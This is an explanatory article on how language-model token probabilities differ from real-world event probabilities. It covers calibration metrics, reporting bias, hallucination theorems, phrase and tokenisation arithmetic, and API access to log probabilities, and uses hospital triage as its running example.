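# Language-model token probabilities and the probabilities of real-world events

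## Token probabilities, event probabilities and calibration

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Chatbots use these probabilities to build their replies one piece at a time. People also ask a model a question and read the probability of the answer word as the chance that the answer is true or that the event will happen.

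Suppose a hospital gives a language model a nurse's note about a patient and asks whether the patient needs urgent review. The model gives the word "urgent" a probability of 0.6. That number estimates how often "urgent" would come next after such a note in text like the model's training data. The doctor wants to know what proportion of patients in this condition will come to harm if nobody sees them soon. The two numbers may agree, but the calculation doesn't ensure that they do. *TRIAGE* (2026), a method for predicting risk from irregular hospital measurements, uses the next-word probability of the answer as the patient's risk score in a preliminary study.

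### Where the 0.6 comes from

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. For each token $v$ in the vocabulary the network computes a score $z_v$, which can be any real number. A function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that are positive and sum to one:

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v/T)}{\sum_u \exp(z_u/T)}$$

The result is the token probability, the probability that a particular token comes next given the text so far. The user or operator sets the constant $T$, called the temperature. Training fits the probabilities at $T=1$, and any other value changes them without adding information about the patient. Suppose that at $T=1$ "urgent" has probability 0.6, "routine" has 0.3 and one other token has 0.1. The probability of "urgent" rises to 0.78 at $T=0.5$ and falls to 0.47 at $T=2$. Estimating the probability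 by generating many answers and counting them can also give a distorted figure, because most chat systems drop unlikely tokens before sampling. At $T=1$, if the system keeps only the smallest set of tokens that covers 90% of the probability, "urgent" will appear in two thirds of the answers.

Longer answers need the chain rule. The probability of a whole phrase $w_1,\dots,w_m$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place:

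$$P(w_1,\dots,w_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} p(w_t \mid x, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The last factor in a phrase probability is the probability of a special end marker. Without it, the product is the probability that the answer begins with the phrase. If "urgent" has probability 0.6 and the end marker has probability 0.5 after it, then the complete answer "urgent" has a phrase probability of 0.3. The other 0.3 belongs to all the longer answers that begin with the same token, including "urgent review is not necessary". Every further token multiplies the product by a number no greater than one, so a long wording usually gets a lower probability than a short wording of the same thing. The probability of a meaning is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings.

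The scores come from training. Developers first train a network on a very large body of text, adjusting it to reduce the log loss, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A model with only this training is called a base model. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that no term in this training objective refers to the world. A base model will give a high probability to a false sentence that people write often, because doing so reduces the log loss. The models that the public uses have also had post-training, in which developers use example answers or reinforcement learning to make the model follow instructions and earn reward. This often leaves the model's probabilities too extreme.

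### What the doctor wants to know

"Needs urgent review" does not yet have a probability, because two doctors could watch the same patient and still disagree about whether it was true. It must first be replaced with an outcome from a declared list of mutually exclusive states of the world that somebody can check, such as "moves to intensive care or dies within 24 hours" and "neither". *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (2026) compared the urgency levels chosen by seven language models with those that physicians had assigned to 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, and the best model matched the physicians' level in 61.7% of cases. This figure measures agreement with the physicians' judgement on arrival, so a model could match them perfectly and still repeat every mistake they made about who would get worse.

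Once the outcome is fixed, its probability given the evidence follows from Bayes' rule. Let $Y$ be the outcome and $E$ the evidence in the note:

$$P(Y \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(E \mid Y)\,P(Y) + P(E \mid \text{not } Y)\,P(\text{not } Y)}$$

Suppose 10% of patients on a ward deteriorate, and a set of findings appears in 60% of those who do and 10% of those who do not. The probability of deterioration given the findings is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.09), or 0.4. On a ward where only 2% deteriorate, the same findings give a probability of 0.11. If the note does not mention the ward, the model receives identical text in both places and returns the same token probability, which cannot be correct for both wards.

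### Calibration, and how to score it

Nobody can check a probability of 0.6 against one patient, who either deteriorates or does not. What people can check is a group. With two outcomes, a forecaster is calibrated if, among all the cases that received the forecast $q$, a fraction $q$ turned out true:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat p = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q \text{ the forecaster uses}$$

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) stresses that calibration describes groups of predictions and implies nothing about any single one. Calibration also depends on both the forecaster and the population, as the two wards show.

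With more than two outcomes, calibration can mean different things. Top-label calibration, also called confidence calibration, requires only that the outcome with the highest probability come true as often as that probability implies. Full calibration requires that, among cases that received the distribution $(q_1,\dots,q_k)$, the outcomes occur with exactly those frequencies. Suppose a model always gives 0.6 to "goes home", 0.3 to "stays on the ward" and 0.1 to "intensive care", while the true frequencies are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Its top label is perfectly calibrated, but it understates the need for intensive care by a factor of three. Most published results on language models concern top-label calibration, which is reasonable if the aim is to know when to trust an answer, but not enough for a doctor who worries mainly about the less likely outcome.

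The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts $n$ forecasts into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ by size, takes the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{M} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{freq}(B_b) - \text{conf}(B_b)\bigr|$$

The measure depends on the bins, and bins with few forecasts bias it upwards. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster says 0.7 ten times, seven of the events will happen on average, but the actual number will usually be higher or lower. The expected gap between the forecast and the observed frequency is 0.11 from chance alone. Wide bins can bias the measure downwards, because forecasts that are too high can cancel out ones that are too low in the same bin.

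Scoring rules avoid bins by grading each forecast separately. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, coded 1 or 0. The log loss is $-\ln$ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Take ten forecasts of 0.7, of which seven come true. Each success costs $(1-0.7)^2 = 0.09$ and each failure costs $0.7^2 = 0.49$, so the mean is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. (Brom and Weigang use a version for many options that sums over all of them, and with two outcomes it gives exactly double, 0.42.) If the true frequency is $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected Brier score is

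$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

which is smallest at $q=p$. Exaggeration and false modesty both cost points. A score with this feature is a proper scoring rule, and log loss is another. Log loss depends only on the probability of what actually happened, so the loss on a phrase is simply the sum of the losses on its tokens. It also has no upper limit: a forecaster who gives probability zero to something that happens scores infinitely badly, where the Brier score charges 1.

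Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who learns that 70% of patients on a ward deteriorate, and gives every patient a probability of 0.7, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help doctors decide whom to see first. *Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023) gives the example of predicting a fair coin. Someone who always says 50% is calibrated, and so is someone who always says 0% or 100% and is always right. They differ in discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that turn out true than to those that do not. The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect ranking. The four forecasters below all see the same ten patients, seven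 of whom deteriorate.

| Forecasts | ECE | Brier score | Log loss | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for everyone | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 for everyone | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 for the seven, 0.4 for the other three | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 1 for the seven, 0 for the other three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The timid forecaster in the third row has the worst calibration error in the table, but it beats the base-rate forecaster on both scoring rules because it ranks the events perfectly and only its probabilities are inaccurate.

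Both patterns occur with real patients. In *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) gave the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients to two post-trained models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat. They asked whether each patient had sepsis, with "A. Yes" and "B. No" as the choices, and applied a softmax to the scores of the two options. The resulting probabilities all lay between 0.323 and 0.337, and across the diagnoses they tried, the mean AUROC was 0.499, no better than guessing. Yet the ECE for sepsis was 0.07, slightly better than the 0.09 of a conventional classifier trained on the same records, probably because 43% of the patients had sepsis, which is not far from the probability of about a third that every patient received. On arrhythmia, which 16% of patients had, the same method had an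 ECE of 0.18 with one model and 0.21 with the other, compared with 0.02 for the classifier.

*DIASENTINEL* (2026), a system that screens for diabetes, errs in the opposite direction. Its developers fine-tuned a model on one hospital's records and took a softmax over two answer tokens. The raw probabilities averaged 0.213 on the test patients, but only about 6% of them developed diabetes within a year. The model still ranked patients usefully, with an AUROC of 0.737, and a correction fitted on known cases lowered the probabilities to the right level. The final Brier score was 0.054, compared with 0.21 in the worked example. But nearly any sensible forecast of a rare event has a low Brier score, so a better comparison is with a forecast of the base rate. Giving every patient a probability of 0.06 would score about 0.056.

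### Three questions that share a name

The definition of calibration doesn't specify what counts as "turning out true". For a language model, this could mean at least three things, and writers often say "calibrated" without specifying which one they mean.

A model has token calibration when the probabilities it assigns to tokens match how often those tokens come next in real text. Training pushes a base model directly towards this, because log loss is a proper scoring rule and the true frequencies of the text minimise it. Real networks only approach that minimum, so token calibration isn't guaranteed. Aboulalaâ stresses that token calibration concerns which token comes next and entails nothing about calibration about whether an assertion is true.

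Answer calibration instead compares the model's confidence with how often its answers are correct. A token probability is a natural measure of that confidence when one token is the entire answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, give multiple-choice and true/false questions as the settings where this holds. If a model is asked for the capital of France in free text, it may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so no single token's probability measures its confidence in the answer. Written reasoning adds another problem. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematical questions, notes that an answer can be highly likely given the wrong reasoning that precedes it. For example, once a model has written out a faulty sum, the faulty total is nearly certain to come next.

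The doctor needs event calibration, which means that the probabilities match how often the event happens. The diabetes study tested this directly. Gao and colleagues tested something close to it, using diagnoses that physicians had made from the full chart as their reference. dynomight tested it for forecasts that a model writes out as numbers, by giving GPT-4 the text of 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold. Events that GPT-4 gave a 20% probability happened about 35–40% of the time, and those it gave 80% happened about 60–75% of the time.

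In the hospital example, the three counts could differ for the same group of notes in which the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.6. The next word might be "urgent" in 60% of comparable records, a senior physician might agree with that word in half of them, and 15% of the patients might end up in intensive care. The model would then be calibrated on tokens, but 0.6 would greatly overstate the patients' risk of needing intensive care.

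### The GPT-4 plots

The belief that base models are calibrated comes largely from two plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and recorded the probability that the model gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D. It then sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted the share of correct options in each. For the base model, this share closely matched the probability, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074, and the report describes the damage to calibration as significant.

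This tests answer calibration in the most favourable setting, because the answer was a single letter, the list of options was complete, and an answer key settled which option was correct. The method also partly explains the very low error. Three of every four options are wrong, so a strong model fills the lowest bins with options it gives almost no probability, and the gap between probability and accuracy in those bins can hardly be large. This doesn't make the result false, and later work on examinations supports it. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4's answers to US medical licensing questions with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, against 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. But predicting a patient's next 24 hours is different, because an examination question has an answer that is fixed when the question is written,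 and it usually contains what a candidate needs to find that answer.

The plots are still influential partly because little has replaced them. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. People also repeat the finding without its conditions. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the premise that pre-trained models are "typically well-calibrated". Under dynomight's post about market forecasts, one reader replied that base models in some cases have perfect calibration, and others linked to the GPT-4 report. A reader called Sune objected that when a model writes a number as its forecast, being good at predicting text would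 make that number calibrated only if the forecasts in the training data were calibrated, which Sune thought very unlikely.

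## Why the frequency of a statement differs from the frequency of an event

Sune's objection applies to much more than written forecasts. A model trained on text estimates how often people write a statement, and that frequency matches how often the event happens only under conditions that ordinary writing rarely meets.

Log loss rewards a model for matching the frequencies of its training text, so a high probability means "typical, not correct", as Aboulalaâ puts it.

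### From events to statements

A statement in a text depends on the state of the world and on what a writer does in that state. The probability of a statement $s$ after a context $c$ is therefore a sum over the possible states $w$:

$$P(s \mid c) = \sum_w P(w \mid c)\,P(\text{a writer says } s \mid w, c)$$

The factor $P(w \mid c)$ is the event probability the doctor wants. The other factor depends on what writers notice, believe, and think is worth mentioning. The text used to train a model reflects only the combination of the two.

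Let $s_w$ be the statement that reports state $w$. Its probability has a part that comes from true reports and a part that comes from false ones:

$$P(s_w \mid c) = P(w \mid c)\,P(s_w \mid w, c) + \sum_{w' \neq w} P(w' \mid c)\,P(s_w \mid w', c)$$

If writers are truthful, the sum on the right is zero. If they also report every event once and always in the same form, then $P(s_w \mid w, c) = 1$ and the statement has the same probability as the event. When a hundred newspapers describe one crash, the second condition fails because the crash then appears in the text a hundred times.

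Truthful writers can leave some events out without doing harm, as long as they do so evenly. If they report a share $r_w$ of the cases in state $w$, then among the reports

$$P(w \mid \text{reported}, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)\,r_w}{\sum_{w'} P(w' \mid c)\,r_{w'}}$$

and the rates cancel when they are the same for every state. A hospital that wrote up a random tenth of its patients would produce text with the right frequencies. A hospital that wrote up its most interesting patients would not.

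In an invented example, 90% of bananas are yellow and 10% are green. Writers mention the colour of only 5% of yellow bananas, because readers assume it, but they mention the colour of 45% of green ones. Out of 1,000 bananas, 45 of the 900 yellow ones are therefore described as yellow, and 45 of the 100 green ones as green. Text that names a colour is evenly split, so a model that has learned this text perfectly gives "green" a probability of 0.5. Training would penalize the model for giving the true shares, because probabilities of 0.1 for "green" and 0.9 for "yellow" would produce an average log loss of 1.20 on this text, compared with 0.69 for an even split.

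Someone who knows the reporting rates can undo the distortion by dividing each count by its rate. This gives 45/0.05 = 900 yellow bananas and 45/0.45 = 100 green ones, or in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{yellow})}{P(\text{green})} = \frac{\text{text share of yellow}}{\text{text share of green}} \times \frac{r_{\text{green}}}{r_{\text{yellow}}} = 1 \times \frac{0.45}{0.05} = 9$$

But people rarely know the rates. To find the 5%, someone would have to count the yellow bananas that nobody described, and anyone who could do that would already know how common yellow bananas are. The rates can't be worked out from the text alone, because the same even split would appear if half of all bananas were yellow and writers mentioned both colours equally often. The rates also depend on the kind of text, since a recipe and a greengrocer's stock list mention colour for different reasons. Collecting more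 text of the same kind only gives a more precise estimate of the 50%.

### Measured reporting bias

This distortion is usually called reporting bias. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) looked for it in phrase counts from about a trillion words of web text. People wrote "murdered" almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" 15 times as often as "was on time". "Won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners.

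For transport accidents, the paper also gives the number of actual crashes in the United States in 2006. Dividing mentions by crashes gives a rough idea of how unequal reporting can be.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,276 |

The last column isn't a true reporting rate, because the web text also covers other years and countries, and many pages can discuss the same crash. Still, the figure for planes is about 18,000 times the figure for cars, and a gap that large would be hard to explain without reporting bias.

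Gordon and Van Durme trace the bias partly to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more, which explains why people leave out what everyone expects. But people also report unsurprising things that they value, such as homes lost in a forest fire, and ignore unusual things that are trivial, such as a scratch on someone's arm. A simple correction that lowers the probability of rare events would therefore fail in many cases.

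Text carries some information about ordinary events indirectly. As Gordon and Van Durme point out, "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. A model could pick up these implications if it learns more than which words appear next to each other.

Early language models seem to have learned how often people mention things more than how often those things occur. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021), in *The World of an Octopus*, asked people how often each of 521 common objects has each of 11 colours. In Google's corpus of books, "green banana" was more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". Writers named a colour in 5.6% of mentions of objects with one typical colour, but in 20.3% of mentions of objects that can be any colour. The researchers then tested 14 models trained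 only on text, from the GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, and found that the models' colour distributions were closer to those in the text than to people's ratings.

Larger models did better. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked PaLM and GPT-3 for the typical colours of objects and concluded that very large text-only models can overcome some of the reporting bias, specifically the part caused by words appearing near each other. This is good evidence that the models can identify yellow as the typical colour of bananas, but they can do so without giving yellow a probability near 90%.

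*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggested that models struggle to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones because text overrepresents the unlikely ones. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested 35 base models, including members of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, on sentences about typical events, atypical but possible events, and impossible events. The models' predictions did not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones. The test does not establish whether reporting bias is the cause, but it shows that the models' probabilities are not event frequencies, since an impossible event has a frequency of zero.

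In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), Kamath, Hessel and colleagues tested whether more data would solve the problem in models that connect images with text. They estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a collection of billions of web images, describe where one object is relative to another. The word "black" appears in 3.2%. On questions about position, number, negation and time, open-source models scored 54 points below people on average. More data, larger models and captions translated from other languages did not close the gap. Asking annotators for the missing details did help, because it changed what they wrote. The experiments measured reasoning about pictures, not the accuracy of probabilities, but the result matches the formula's prediction that a larger sample from writers with the same habits has the same bias.

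### Completions, responses and events

The position paper *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) distinguishes three distributions that people often treat as one. The completion distribution describes how real text continues. The response distribution describes what a model should output when each answer earns a score, in which case the best policy is always to give the highest-scoring answer. The event distribution gives the probabilities of states of the world.

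Wagner and Abend illustrate the difference between predicting the next word in a text and answering a question about it with the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". If "are" comes next in 80% of real texts, an ideal language model gives it a probability of 0.8. If the prompt instead quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to follow, the right answer is "are", and an ideal answerer gives it a probability of 1. They argue that some researchers have wrongly treated a gap between these two numbers as a defect in the model.

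To relate text to events, they consider three cases, which they illustrate with a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time.

- **One outcome described in many ways.** Some writers put "Heads" and others put "The coin landed on heads". If 60% of the reports of heads use the single word, that word has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The number reflects both the coin and people's choice of wording.
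- **An observed outcome.** The writer has seen the coin and says how it landed. If writers report every toss truthfully and in the same words, "heads" has a probability of 0.7, as it should. If they report every tail but only half of the heads, it falls to 0.35/(0.35 + 0.30), or 0.54.
- **An unobserved outcome.** The writer has not seen the coin and must guess. Somebody who always guesses heads is right 70% of the time, while somebody who guesses heads at random on 70% of tosses is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Sensible writers therefore always say heads, and a model that learns from them gives "heads" a probability of 1.

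The text would show 0.7 in the last case only if writers knew the coin's bias and guessed at random in proportion to it, which would make their guesses less accurate. Wagner and Abend conclude that people who want event probabilities should ask the model to state them.

This distinction probably helps to explain why GPT-4's base model did so well on examination questions. The answers in training text often come from people with the answer key, who have in effect observed the outcome and report it with one letter. A model that can't determine the answer therefore minimises its loss by giving each option a probability equal to how often it is correct in questions the model treats as similar. A nurse who writes "urgent" in a note is instead recording a judgement, because nobody knows yet what will happen.

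Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether models' probabilities match the frequencies in a population. They built 169 tasks from ten sources of US data on subjects such as health, income, education and crime. One question is whether a 16-year-old has ever used marijuana, with "yes" and "no" as lettered options. They divided the probability of each letter by the total for all the options, and averaged over different orders of the options to remove any preference for a letter. They then compared the resulting distribution with the survey data. A score of 100 meant that the two were statistically indistinguishable, and 0 meant that the model did no better than simple baselines such as an equal probability for every answer.

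The best models averaged 22 on tasks where the question gave one fact about the person and 17 where it gave two to five. When the researchers instead asked for the probability and offered a list of ranges, the best scores rose to 41 and 33. They also calculated the score of a forecaster who ignores age, sex and everything else and gives everyone the overall rate in the population. This forecaster averaged 46 on a subset of 63 tasks, and the researchers note that using it as the zero point would reduce every model's score to about zero, including the scores of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which did better than the open models. Those two models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

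The low scores for answer tokens reflect more than reporting bias. Suppose that 20% of 16-year-olds have used marijuana. The most accurate answer to a yes-or-no question about one of them is "no", so a model that gives "no" a probability of 1 answers well but scores zero on this benchmark, even if it has learned the 20% rate. The higher scores for stated ranges suggest that this difference between answering and estimating explains some of the low scores. Scores are still low when the question is about the probability itself, so the models also seem to lack accurate knowledge of the rates or to have trouble using it.

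### When the writers are wrong

Wagner and Abend use the shape of the Earth as an example of false belief. Drawing on a 2022 survey of American adults, they imagine a model that answers "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%. In the reporting formula, the state "round" has a probability of 1, but 10% of writers still say "flat". The statement "flat" therefore has a probability of 0.1, while the probability that the Earth is flat is zero. A model could match this population perfectly and still tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat, without mentioning that most people disagree and all the evidence is against it. Wagner and Abend would prefer an answer that describes both opinions and the evidence.

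Ordinary text is not even a reliable source for the 10%. Survey researchers can choose their sample and weight the answers, but in a collection of text, people who write a lot about a subject are counted many times. This is one reason some people have proposed labeling training text by its source.

The share of people who believe something can also understate its probability. Suppose 101 people judge a question with two possible answers, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. About 60% will answer correctly, but the majority will be correct about 98% of the time. If their mistakes have a common cause, such as a misleading article they all read, the majority may be no more reliable than one person. Converting the share into a probability therefore requires knowing how the people formed their opinions.

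### False statements from true text

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) prove that a well-calibrated model would still state some falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Their result concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. A "hallucination" here is a plausible but false statement of this kind.

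"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" defines calibration by comparing a model with real text. A model is calibrated if, for every probability $z$, the pieces of information it generates with probability $z$ have an average frequency of $z$ in real text. The definition applies to meanings rather than tokens, so different wordings of the same fact count together. It does not depend on whether the information is true.

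Suppose that each training document reports one lunch, all the reports are true, and 20% of future reports will concern lunches that do not appear in the training data. A calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to lunches outside the training data, because otherwise it would overstate how often people write about the lunches in it. The data does not show which of these other lunches happened, and the possible lunches that did not happen vastly outnumber those that did. Nearly all of the 20% therefore goes to false statements. Each has a tiny probability, but together they make up about a fifth of what the model writes about lunch.

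The 20% can be estimated from the training data with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It is approximately the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents $n$. Calling this estimate $\widehat{MF}$, Kalai and Vempala show that for at least 99% of training sets

$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

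With a million documents, a million possible falsehoods for every fact, perfect calibration and $\widehat{MF} = 0.2$, the rate is at least 19%.

The theorem assumes that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, that the training text has no errors, and that falsehoods far outnumber facts. It also requires regularity, meaning that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected frequency in text. Kalai and Vempala prove a weaker version that doesn't require equal expected frequencies, but *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version is uninformative once the training data is large enough compared with the number of unseen statements.

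Many errors have causes that the theorem does not cover. Arithmetic follows rules that a model can learn, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get sums wrong. There is also no statistical reason for it to get facts wrong when they appear many times in its training data. The titles of published articles usually appear in several places, so Kalai and Vempala suggest that invented references must have some other cause, such as the model's limited capacity.

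Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive a prompt and can answer "I don't know". They did this by comparing writing with an easier task, deciding whether a given response is valid. Take a test set in which half the responses are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random errors, and use the model as a classifier that accepts any response whose probability exceeds a threshold. Then

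$$\text{error rate} \geq 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

where $V_c$ and $E_c$ are the sets of valid and erroneous responses to the prompt $c$. The threshold is one divided by the smallest number of possible errors for any prompt. The term $\delta$ is a weak measure of miscalibration: the difference between the total probability that the model gives to responses above the threshold and the total that they have in the text. Log loss tends to make it small. If the model gave these responses too much probability in total, scaling them all down would reduce the loss, so a model flexible enough to make that change will tend to learn it.

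Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, and knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with another's. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to give false birthdays at least 20% of the time. With 100 million training examples, the correction terms in their theorem other than $\delta$ lower this bound by about two percentage points. Errors in real training text, which the theorem doesn't account for, would probably raise the rate further.

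Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A system could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but it would have a large $\delta$ because its answers would not match the distribution of real text.

Wagner and Abend argue that calibration isn't the right goal for a model that generates answers. If a model has one answer that is 60% likely to be correct, it will be right more often if it always gives that answer than if it gives it 60% of the time. This is a good reason not to want a question-answering system to be calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, but it doesn't refute their theorem. Log loss pushes a base model towards the distribution of its training text whether or not anyone wants the resulting answers, and Kalai and Vempala expect developers to use post-training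 to reduce false statements, which would make the model less calibrated.

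## From tokens to phrases to declared outcomes

Suppose again that a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and that 40% of the people who report heads write a longer sentence, such as Wagner and Abend's "the coin landed on heads". The single word "heads" then has a probability of 0.42, and the longer sentences have a total probability of 0.28. Adding the two gives the coin's true probability of heads, 0.7. The sum is harder to calculate for a real model, because it has to include every wording the model might use, and somebody has to decide what each wording means. Both steps can introduce errors even when the token probabilities are perfect.

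### The probability of a phrase

Suppose a model reads a nurse's note and might answer "urgent review". It gives "urgent" a probability of 0.50, then "review" 0.96 and the end marker 0.94. The probability of the complete phrase is 0.50 × 0.96 × 0.94 = 0.45. Software usually adds the logarithms instead (−0.693 − 0.041 − 0.062 = −0.796), because the product for a long text becomes too small for a computer to store accurately.

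The end marker matters most when phrases share a beginning. Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, distinguish the probability of a string from its prefix probability, which is the total probability of all texts that begin with it. Here "urgent" has a prefix probability of 0.50 and "urgent review" has 0.48. Adding them to get 0.98 would count every answer that begins with "urgent review" twice, because it also begins with "urgent". Complete phrases are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added. Different capitals or punctuation make a different string, so "Urgent review." needs its own calculation.

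Long phrases have low probabilities, and some evaluators compensate by dividing the log probability by the number of tokens, which is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. This can help a model choose between options of different lengths, but the results are not probabilities. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.25 has a mean of 0.50, and a four-token answer with a probability of 0.15 has a mean of 0.62. These add up to 1.12, although the model can give only one of the answers. A sum over wordings doesn't need this correction, because a long wording's low probability is its share of the total.

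Tokenisation is another complication, because different sequences of tokens can spell the same string. GPT-2's tokeniser always turns "the" into one token, but "t" followed by "he" produces the same letters. Vieira and colleagues call the tokeniser's own version the canonical encoding. Training text contains nothing else, yet a softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so a model also gives some probability to the other encodings. The full probability of a string is the sum over all of them:

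$$P(\text{string} \mid x) = \sum_{\text{token sequences that spell it}} P(\text{sequence} \mid x)$$

Even the short string "Hello, world" has hundreds of encodings, so most people score only the canonical one. For a short answer, this usually leaves out little probability, because the model gives each noncanonical token a very small probability, but the omissions add up over a long text. Vieira and colleagues found that ruling out noncanonical text improved the log loss of Llama 3.1-8B by about 1.4 bits per text, which implies that only about 40% of the texts it generates are fully canonical. For a two-word triage answer, a more likely mistake is to end the prompt with a space. Many tokenisers attach the space to the start of the next word, so a prompt that ends with one forces the model into an encoding that was rare in its training data.

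### Phrases that a service does not reveal

Anyone who has a model's weights can feed in any phrase and read the probability of each of its tokens, but a commercial service usually reveals only the few most probable tokens at each position. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, warns that a phrase missing from these lists is "unknown, not impossible". Setting its probability to zero makes the total probability of the outcome it describes too low.

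The lists do limit how large the missing probability can be. If a service shows five tokens with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, all the other tokens share the remaining 0.05, and none of them can have more than 0.04, the lowest probability shown. So if "immediate" isn't shown, "immediate escalation" has a probability between 0 and 0.04. The user can use this range in the rest of the calculation, but it widens with every unlisted wording, up to 0.05 in total for wordings whose first token is missing.

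Dixon avoided the problem by restricting two small OpenAI models to three answer codes and treating anything left over as a fourth result. The three codes always covered at least 0.9999998 of the probability. This restriction makes the arithmetic nearly exact, but as Dixon points out, it doesn't validate the same calculation for free text.

Commercial services are also withdrawing token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, doesn't return log probabilities, the form in which services report token probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to stop requesting log probabilities from GPT-6 models unless they turn reasoning off. Developers can't turn it off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, but they can in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these three can still return log probabilities.

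Turning reasoning off may not be enough to get log probabilities. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned an empty list of log probabilities whenever the request imposed a fixed output format. This is a problem because a fixed format is one of the easiest ways to keep answers within a declared list.

Google introduced log probabilities for its Gemini models in July 2025, when Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, and was told that the 3.X models intentionally no longer provide them. J_Kvt still received log probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in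 Vertex API?*, reported that they had stopped working on 2.5 as well.

The 2025 version of *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reported that 23% of the reachable services on the market returned log probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, 2026) found that these log probabilities usually vary when someone repeats the same request, so a careful user averages them over several requests.

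### Counting sampled answers

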